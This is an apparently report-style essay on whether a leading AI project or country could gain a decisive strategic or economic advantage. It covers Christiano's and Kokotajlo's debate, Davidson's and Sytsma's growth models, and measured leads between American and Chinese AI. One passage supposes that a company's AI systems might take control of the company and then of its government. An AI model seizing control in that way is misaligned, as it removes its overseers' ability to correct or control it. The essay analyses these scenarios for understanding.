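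Such a slowdown would help the follower. These calculations keep the lead time at six months, so if the leader's growth levels off, the follower reaches the same level six months later and the gap closes. A growing gap is therefore not enough to make a lead insurmountable. The leader also has to use its temporary superiority to stop the follower, or find a way to keep growing faster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the contrary belief that once AI systems do all the AI research, any gap can only grow, at an ever faster pace, so that even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

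### A small group against the rest of the world

The comparison so far is between the leader and one follower at a time. Christiano objects in his note to Grace's guide that the leader has to compete with everyone else combined. A small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for the difference in size. So big groups normally overtake small ones. War gives countries a reason to withhold technology from enemies but also to share it with allies, and Christiano expects sharing to spread until at most a handful of factions are left.

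Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That gain would have made the team equivalent to only about an eighth of the world economy, which produced about $80 trillion a year at the time. One reader replied that the team would not need to outproduce everyone if it could defeat their armies or steal from them. Christiano answered that a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its property seized than to get away with seizing everyone else's.

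The 10,000-fold figure depends on the project's initial resources. A project with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same position, and a large state would need even less. The objection is therefore strongest against the small, obscure project that Bostrom thought might succeed, and weaker against a company or government that already controls a noticeable share of the world's resources.

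Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very rapid change in capability could produce a decisive lead, especially if it took the world by surprise. He thought a sudden change in the value of resources could also produce one. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent if its kind of research suddenly became the most important. He thought both scenarios unlikely, and saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if progress was more gradual.

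### Thirty years compressed into three

In a 2019 reply, Kokotajlo accepted gradual progress. He argued that even if the future was "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", as he had heard Christiano describe it, there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He starts from the claim that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He writes that in air combat between planes built thirty years apart, only ammunition would limit the newer side. If a great power had ever got thirty years ahead of all the others, it could have taken over the world.

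If history runs ten times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as a thirty-year lead used to be. If it runs a hundred times faster, 0.3 years, or less than four months, should be enough. Nobody got thirty years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, but Kokotajlo thinks leads of a few months to a few years are fairly common in technology.

In one model, a project can pull far ahead of its competitors without innovating faster than everyone else combined, though people often argue that it must. Each project either publishes an innovation or hoards it, and can use all the public innovations as well as its own private ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public innovations, the leader has hoarded another 100, and its nearest competitor has hoarded 10. The leader can use 1,100 and the competitor 1,010, even though the rest of the world has discovered far more than the leader has. If projects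 with more innovations also discover new ones faster, the gap grows.

For this to work, the leader has to keep its secrets for several years. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not speed up by anything like 10 to 100 times, because the people and institutions would be much the same as today. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but he thinks a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project does.

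The leader also has to survive without selling its best technology. Kokotajlo's example is DeepMind, an AI company that had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. The example may not carry over far to an economy growing many times faster than today's, where a firm that sold its technology could quickly become much richer than one living on old investments. Kokotajlo also allows for government funding, which would be easier to sustain because a government can tax the growth.

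In the future Christiano imagines, the leading AI companies "go quiet" while continuing to benefit from public research. The first is a year ahead, but leaks and sales reduce its lead to six months. He equates six months at that point with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50 years. Six months therefore reaches the thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster, and at the slower end of his range it equals only five years.

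Kokotajlo also considered whether the other projects could form a coalition and cut the leader off from their discoveries. He argued that this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends more on rare, talented people talking face to face than on the activity of millions. His argument is less convincing if computing power is the main constraint, since allies can pool computers without putting their researchers in one room. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive strategic advantage. This lets him keep the wording of his conclusion but weakens its meaning. As he conceded, it sounds odd to call the entire world economy a project that has won, although fewer people would control a coalition of AI developers.

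### The step that failed

Kokotajlo later restated the argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and identified three contested claims in it. He still defended two of them, that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during such a takeoff and that leads of this length are reasonably common today. He withdrew the third, that a leader had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for a few years while progress sped up.

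A leader's stock of hoarded ideas can grow while its lead in time shrinks. Suppose the leader has 300 more ideas than the follower, and the follower gains 100 a year, so the lead is three years. Then progress speeds up tenfold, and most of the new ideas are public. The leader now gains 1,000 a year, 900 from the public stock and 100 of its own, while the follower gains the same 900 and 80 of its own. After a year, the leader is 320 ideas ahead, but the follower needs only about four months to gain that many.

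Kokotajlo compares public progress to a strong wind behind two cars on a motorway ramp. The wind slightly increases the distance between the cars, but the second car covers that distance much sooner than it would without the wind.

The speed-up has therefore brought the leader almost no closer to domination. Its lead has gone from a tenth of what it needed (three years out of thirty) to a ninth (four months out of three years). Kokotajlo writes that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He told a reader that the corrected argument nearly reversed his original conclusion, because the more widely progress is spread among projects, the harder it is for any of them to pull away.

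If every project instead keeps all its discoveries secret, the follower has to make each one for itself. Its lag stays at three years, and a tenfold speed-up makes those three years decisive. The value of a lead therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own work. This also helps explain why fast change so often hurts ordinary pioneers, because much of that change comes from outside the pioneering firm and followers can use it too.

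Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible if research is concentrated enough. He guessed that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain one, though he gave no calculation for the figure. He also thought that secrets would probably spread more slowly than technology advanced, but was unsure whether this would offset the shrinking lead.

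Christiano and Kokotajlo were closer on states than on companies. Christiano agreed that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time if progress accelerated. Kokotajlo answered that a company could gain a state's power without fighting it. The company might take control of its own government through lobbying and activism backed by advanced technology, perhaps after its AI systems had taken control of the company.

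### How fast followers can copy

Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that followers might keep up because copying is easier than discovering. For example, he thinks OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model alone made similar systems much easier to build. The announcement included a graph showing how the model's performance rose with the computing power it used to answer a question.

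In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo objected that people take apart a foreign product and learn from it at human speed, so if the leader is advancing 100 times faster than normal, the product will be obsolete before they understand it. Davidson replied that if AI makes designing a technology 100 times faster, it should make copying at least 100 times faster too, since the copier starts with more clues.

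They turned out to be imagining different followers. Kokotajlo was thinking of a country without superintelligent AI, and agreed that if both sides had it, copying might speed up almost as much as invention. Davidson had assumed that followers would have powerful AI of their own or could buy access to the leader's. He estimated that under the rapid progress described in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much more intelligent and thinking four times as fast. He accepted that a follower that far behind might well be unable to copy new products in time.

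Bostrom had anticipated part of this in 2014. A follower that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's discoveries or have the equipment to use them, much as a racing cyclist who falls too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. An AI project might also keep secrets better than a human one, because it has no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe, though Bostrom notes that the AI itself could be especially easy to steal.

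More recent modelling includes copying explicitly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines what happens when a leading country restrains its AI development. In its model, the rival starts six months behind and gains from knowledge developed at the frontier. How fast that knowledge spreads determines how long the rival takes to catch up.

Davidson's remaining hope for followers is that rapid software improvement must eventually end, after which they could obtain AI about as good as the leader's. They might then have years to catch up while the leader was still building factories and robots. But Kokotajlo expects the leader's industry to grow so quickly that followers would be too late.

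## When a lead makes itself larger

A leader's economy could keep growing faster than its followers' even after they had copied its AI software. Better technology brings in money for more computers, and wider use shows developers what to improve, so being ahead can help the leader get further ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) works out when this feedback is stronger than the forces that normally help followers catch up.

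A country has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback widens its initial lead until the follower's own policies can no longer restore balance. The advantage depends on the direction in which the gap is moving, so a country only 5 per cent richer than its rival may have it, while one twice as rich lacks it if the gap is closing. This is a less demanding concept than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, since a much richer country cannot necessarily make a poorer one obey.

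### Three gaps and what moves them

Sytsma models two rival blocs whose AI can do any work people can do. The technology gap, *T*, is the leading bloc's advantage in how productive its methods make each unit of labour, human or artificial. The deployment gap, *D*, is its advantage in how widely its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap, *H*, is its advantage in the equipment that runs AI. Together, these produce an income gap, *Y*. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has about a hundred times as much.

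With slightly simplified symbols, the gaps change each year as follows.

- Change in *T* = *φ* + *aT* + *β* × (the smaller of *D* and *H*)
- Change in *D* = *ξ* + *bD* + *ρT* − *τ* × (the amount by which *D* exceeds *H*, if it does)
- Change in *H* = *ψ* + *cH* + *μY*

The terms *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* represent the head start. They increase the gaps for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade away. The other coefficients stay constant.

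| Coefficient | What it does | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Shrinks a technology lead through diffusion if negative; enlarges it through self-improving AI if positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *b* | Shrinks a deployment lead as followers adopt AI too | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *c* | Shrinks a hardware lead as followers build | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | Turns wide use of AI into lessons that improve it | 0 to 1 |
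| *ρ* | Turns better AI into wider use | 0 to 1 |
| *μ* | Turns higher income into more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *τ* | Holds deployment back when hardware runs short | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The evidence behind these ranges is uneven. Sytsma based the decay of deployment leads on the spread of smartphones, and that of hardware leads on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. No historical case provides values for *β* and *ρ*, so Sytsma varied them from no effect to a very strong one.

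If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is *T* + *D*. If hardware is short, the gap is *T* + *H*, because AI that the leader wants to use but cannot run adds nothing.

### How feedback beats decay

Suppose the head start is over, hardware is plentiful, and *a* and *b* are both negative, so each lead would fade if left alone. A deployment gap of size *D* keeps the technology gap from vanishing, because the leader learns from using its AI more. The technology gap settles where this learning just offsets the decay, at *βD* divided by the size of *a*. That gap in turn supports a deployment gap of *ρT* divided by the size of *b*. One trip round the loop has therefore multiplied the original deployment gap by *βρ*/*ab*. If the multiple is below 1, the lead dwindles. It grows if

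*βρ* > *ab*.

For example, suppose both gaps decay at a rate of 0.2 a year. Without the loop, they would halve in about three and a half years. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the loop slows the decay and the gaps take seven years to halve. If both are 0.3, the gaps double every seven years. Since the gaps are logarithms, doubling one squares the corresponding ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after seven years and sixteenfold after fourteen.

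In this loop, which Sytsma calls the development flywheel, a bloc that uses AI more widely learns from that use how to make better AI, which it then uses more widely still. The loop can overcome steady diffusion to the follower, even without AI that improves itself.

A second loop takes over when hardware is short. The leader spends part of its extra income on computers, runs more AI on them, learns from doing so and earns more. With fast investment, this lead grows if

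*βμ* > *a*(*c* + *μ*).

Here *μ* also appears on the right because extra hardware raises income directly, and that income covers part of the cost of replacing the hardware. So a shortage that holds the leader back at first can later protect it, because the follower cannot afford to overcome the same shortage.

This hardware loop is hard to start at ordinary levels of spending. Sytsma set the range of *μ* to match AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 per cent of national income. The low end is close to what the world spent on cloud computing in 2025, and the high end is on the scale of a wartime mobilisation. If technology and hardware leads both decay at 0.2 a year, no *β* in the range satisfies the inequality unless *μ* exceeds 0.033, or roughly 3 per cent of national income.

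The remaining route is self-improving AI, which in the model means that *a* is positive. The product *ab* is then negative and *βρ* is never below zero, so the lead always grows, whatever the values of the other coefficients.

### Four thousand runs

Sytsma simulated 20 years of competition 4,000 times, drawing the coefficients at random from their ranges. The runs covered four lengths of head start, each under fast and slow investment, with equal numbers of runs for all eight combinations. The final outcomes below are averaged over the two investment speeds.

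| Head start | Gaps close | Gaps widen, income gap under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

Overall, 21 per cent of runs converged and 51 per cent reached a hundredfold gap. To open that gap from an equal start, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. If a leader that far ahead puts a tenth of its income into hardware, it spends as much on hardware in one year as the follower earns in ten. In the other 28 per cent of runs the lead grew so slowly that the leader was, on average, only about 30 per cent richer at the end. A lead like this can meet the definition of a decisive economic advantage and still make little difference for a generation.

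A longer head start barely changed the share of runs that converged, because the model's coefficients determine whether gaps widen. The head start determines only how large the gaps are when feedback takes over. Slow investment similarly delays the growth of the income gap without stopping the feedback loops that drive it.

This weakens the usual case for extending a lead by a few months. If the coefficients imply convergence, the extra months shrink along with the rest of the lead, so they matter most where the lead would have grown anyway.

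### How much depends on self-improving AI

The 51 per cent figure depends on how often Sytsma's draws included self-improving AI, so it does not estimate how likely a hundredfold gap is. Sytsma drew the coefficient *a* from the range −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs included self-improvement from the start.

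Of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps, 1,942 (96 per cent) came from runs with self-improving AI, 80 from the hardware loop and 2 from the flywheel. About 78 per cent of runs with self-improving AI reached a hundredfold gap. Among the other runs, about 5 per cent did, and more than half converged. If self-improvement had one chance in ten and everything else in the model stayed the same, 13 per cent of runs would reach a hundredfold gap on average. At even odds, the figure would be 42 per cent.

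Learning from deployment is usually strong enough to matter, though the two flywheel cases could suggest otherwise. If the coefficients are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, *βρ* exceeds *ab* in about 86 per cent of draws without self-improvement. The loop stalls because the leader's use of AI soon exceeds what its hardware can support, and further growth then depends on the much slower cycle of earning revenue and building more hardware.

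AI research is one field where *a* may be positive, because AI already does a good deal of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The paper also cites estimates of the returns to research effort. Fully automated research would keep accelerating if this number were above 1, but not if it were below 1, because ideas would become hard to find too quickly. The central estimates for three fields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. If returns stayed at such levels and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

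A shortage of computing power might prevent an intelligence explosion, since researchers need computers to test their ideas. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion requires that extra research labour can readily substitute for computing power, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) leaves out the computing needed for experiments, and even then an explosion followed in only 49 per cent of its simulations. In its model, AI must take over new research tasks fast enough and also become more efficient fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. The estimated return is 3.45 for new tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, just above the threshold of 1.

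An explosion would not by itself make *a* positive for two decades. The coefficient measures the advantage the leader keeps after diffusion, and a follower also accelerates if it automates its own research or learns most of what the leader discovers. Much depends on how far the leader keeps its discoveries private, as in Kokotajlo's model of hoarding. An explosion could also end early. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60 per cent that one would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and leaves open how far it would go before it stopped. Sytsma's runs with self-improvement take about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap, and *a* stays constant throughout.

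The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough estimate. Sytsma began with Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. Sytsma then assumed that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of it would matter to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader. These assumptions give 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down to 0.50.

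But this calculation has the technology gap growing by a fixed amount each year, whereas *a* multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At a hundredfold technology gap, the model's feedback is 4.6 times the estimate it is based on.

Diffusion may also be faster than Sytsma allows. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that it closes the capability gap at a rate of about 11 per cent a month, and that it accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the outset. Sytsma's fastest rate of decay for a technology lead is 30 per cent a year. The rates are not strictly comparable, because Sytsma's is net of any self-improvement, and the 11 per cent rate comes from assuming that a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped. Still, these two recent models differ widely on the speed of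 diffusion, the most important force against a growing lead.

### What the follower can do about it

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop the leader after falling well behind. In each run that reached the hundredfold gap, the follower acted once the leader's income was five times its own. It could choose "full-stack denial", which slows the leader's research and hardware growth through measures such as controls on advanced chips, or "ecosystem containment", which uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

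| Policy | Hundredfold gap avoided, with self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 67% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 1% | 14% |

Denial works well against the hardware loop because it weakens several links at once. With self-improving AI, growth comes mainly from research, which denial barely affects. The medium version of denial lowers *a* by only 0.04, and *a* can be as high as 0.50, so *a* usually remains positive. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would work better, and the low figures partly reflect the modest package Sytsma chose to test.

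In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to the hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without, though some runs reached it in three. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With self-improvement, strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if the follower acts early enough, roughly twice as often as when the follower acts at a fivefold gap. Without self-improvement, a moderate delay makes strong denial only slightly less successful, so the conclusion applies less well in that case.

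Today's best-known controls on AI chips are American measures to hold back China, a follower, but here the follower has to hold back the leader. That is also difficult in practice, because it works only if the follower or its allies control something the leader needs.

### What the model takes for granted

Sytsma's strongest economic assumption is that AI can perfectly substitute for human labour. One AI worker does the work of between 1 and 16 people, and no job requires a person, so an economy can keep adding AI workers without running short of human ones. When Sytsma relaxed this assumption, a decisive economic advantage remained possible, but the feedback from deployment was weaker while human work still mattered.

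The constant coefficients also make extreme results more likely, because they leave out the fact that a follower far behind has more to copy and better reasons to try. If catching up became easier as the gap widened, some runs that now diverge would converge, and others would level off at a very large gap. Sytsma also assumes that the AI does what its operators want, so the results hold only if nobody loses control of it.

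The same bloc leads in everything at the start, but in practice the places that make the best AI need not be the ones that use it most. Anthropic (2025) reported that people in Singapore used its AI 4.6 times as much as the country's population would suggest, and people in Canada 2.9 times as much. Use also rises with national income, which fits the idea that rich countries will gain most and pull further ahead.

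Sytsma's main reply to those who expect followers to catch up is that they may be focusing on the wrong gap. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it seemed to match the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Its efficient methods narrowed the gap in technology but not the gaps in deployment and hardware. The distinction between these gaps holds even if the simulations exaggerate how often a lead keeps growing.

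### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Sytsma's two blocs have no third parties to trade or ally with. In the Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson asks whether a leader could come to dominate the whole world economy without attacking anyone.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and if they all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. Davidson argues that AI able to do all mental and physical work would change this, because a country could turn output into more artificial workers, who would produce still more output. Growth would then keep speeding up. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size, so a larger country would pull further ahead. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

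If growth does behave this way, a small majority of world output is enough for a lead to keep growing. Suppose a bloc with 55 per cent of world output stops trading with the bloc that has the rest. Its share will be 76 per cent when it has grown tenfold, 96 per cent when it has grown a hundredfold, and 99.6 per cent when it has grown a thousandfold.

A majority of world output is essential because of trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it acted alone, the countries that produce the rest could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Davidson still thinks the United States could reach a majority by itself. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

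Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for instance, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about machines for printing chips. Davidson doubts that this would stop a determined leader. If output fell to a third everywhere, the leader would keep its majority, and an economy that doubled every few weeks would soon recover. The leader could also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to cut it off to get trade terms that let it pull ahead.

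He takes diffusion much more seriously, and not only because copying is easy. A country with abundant AI would have plenty of mental labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers would be elsewhere. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, for example, German manufacturers, and their systems would teach German workers to build advanced robots in Germany. Those robots would then build the next generation there. A government could forbid such sales, but that would make its own country poorer in the short run and might hand the business to Chinese competitors.

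Davidson therefore concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely case is that a bloc of the United States and its allies extends existing controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might make the same effort.

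Members of such a bloc would have some reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer that no such bloc forms. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together. A single country has a government to stop part of its economy from breaking away.

A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals, but it would start with far less. Davidson imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. The company would have to double its stock every month to overtake the rest of the world within nine months. Davidson first estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AI reaches human level. He later judged faster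 doubling more plausible because he thought a software explosion would come first, but he still thinks a company is unlikely to succeed.

Davidson argues that the leader might claim resources that nobody yet owns before growth slows and followers begin to catch up. One such resource is the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If countries took shares of the rest in proportion to their output, a country with 90 per cent of world output at the time could keep 90 per cent of the solar system's energy even after losing its technological lead. Davidson is unsure whether a country with a smaller majority could seize nearly all of it, and he leaves aside the possibility that others would go to war to prevent this.

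## How large the leads in AI are and what reduces them

In Sytsma's simulations, the leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months. Actual leads in AI are near the bottom of that range. In 2026 the top American companies were at most a few months apart, and the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly half a year.

### The leading companies

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, into a scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, so a lead in points can be converted into months.

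Among models released by late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. OpenAI's lead over Meta amounts to less than three months. The order is uncertain because GPT-5.5's plausible range, 155.4 to 165.8, overlaps with those of the other three. By these scores, Google took the lead from OpenAI in February and lost it two weeks later.

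A single scale also hides differences between kinds of work. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published test results for several models, including Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. The percentage scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
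|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 92.9 | 95.5 | 91.4 |
| Computer security puzzles | 65.6 | 70.5 | 39.3 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 80.1 | 78.0 | 41.7 |
| Building attacks on a web browser's code | 57.2 | 40.7 | 21.4 |

Anthropic's model was much better at building attacks, and OpenAI's was somewhat better at the puzzles. Neither company had a general lead.

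### Closed and open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. Closed models stay on their developers' computers. Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open model and finding when a closed model first performed as well. Using this method, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, up from about three in October 2025.

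The same open models were 8 points behind the best closed ones, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. This figure can differ from the measured lag because the lag shows only when closed models passed the open models' level, and closed models may have improved quickly since then. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matches a closed model only 3.4 months older. On another index, however, GLM-5.2 scores 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

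Later tests of particular skills found longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills in October 2026, and about seven months in September on a test of reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly. These results do not prove that the overall gap has grown since May, because they cover narrower abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months in August and found that it was shrinking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

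Public tests probably understate how far followers lag. *How far behind are open models* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, either deliberately or by accident, because the questions are all over the internet. CAISI found a similar discrepancy with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test.

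### American and Chinese developers

By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI similarly put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2.

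Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so these are largely the same models as in the comparison of open and closed systems. The two gaps are therefore not independent evidence.

The gap between American and Chinese AI seemed to be closing in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described China as apparently "rapidly erasing America's lead". Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 19 on which Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Government testers then found that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models in cyber skills (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's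 Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

By autumn, commentators disagreed even about whether the gap was narrowing or widening. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. Both could be right, because a percentage gap depends mostly on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 is within 1 per cent of Mythos Preview in school mathematics, where both get nearly everything right, but scores about half as much at rewriting programs.

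All these comparisons leave out models that companies use internally but have not released. If an American company keeps a new model to itself for three months and a Chinese company releases its model immediately, a measured lag of six months means an actual lag of nine. Followers can hold models back too, so nobody outside the companies knows how large the correction should be.

### What six months are worth

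METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for the best public models.

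If a follower moves along the same path, each lag corresponds to a ratio between its horizon and the leader's.

| Lag | Leader's time horizon, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 5.7 |

A follower six months behind would have a horizon of about eight and a half hours, so the leader could complete a three-working-day task about as reliably as the follower could complete a one-day task.

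The ratios between models' time horizons are more reliable than the horizons in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, which would put the ratio for a six-month gap between 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects all models equally does not change the ratio between any two of them.

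A time horizon three times as long as a rival's does not make a developer three times as powerful. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. Naam acknowledges objections, such as that some of the real tasks may have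 been impossible.

The horizon also doesn't measure how much work a developer can do with its models. A follower with more computers can run more copies of a weaker model, and its engineers can break a long job into shorter ones. These methods work for translating a million documents but not for a research problem in which each step depends on the last, so the same ratio between two models' horizons may be trivial in one field and decisive in another.

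### What helps followers catch up

Followers now do most of the publishing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories release their models' code and weights, and by March 2026 developers had built over 100,000 variants of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. This helps the followers more than it hurts the leaders, because each Chinese company can build on the others' work, much as Kokotajlo's projects share a stock of public ideas, but the leading American companies can use that work too while publishing little of their own.

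Staff take know-how with them when they change employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta, whose models had fallen behind, hired researchers from its main American competitors. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored about as well on Epoch's index as the best models from two months earlier. Meta had also spent heavily on computers, so hiring may explain only part of its recovery.

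A follower can also use distillation, which means sending the leader's better model a large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Distillation can copy only what the leader's model outputs. If that model refuses to write software attacks, for instance, a follower learns little about writing them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at this task. Because distillation needs an existing model to copy, by itself it can bring a follower close to the leader's released models but not past them.

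A rival that stole the leader's model weights would catch up immediately. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked onto a public forum in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems, which shows that insiders can get valuable files out. But a rival that stole a model would still need computers to run it. Unless the rival had also learned how to make such models, it would fall behind again when the leader finished the next one.

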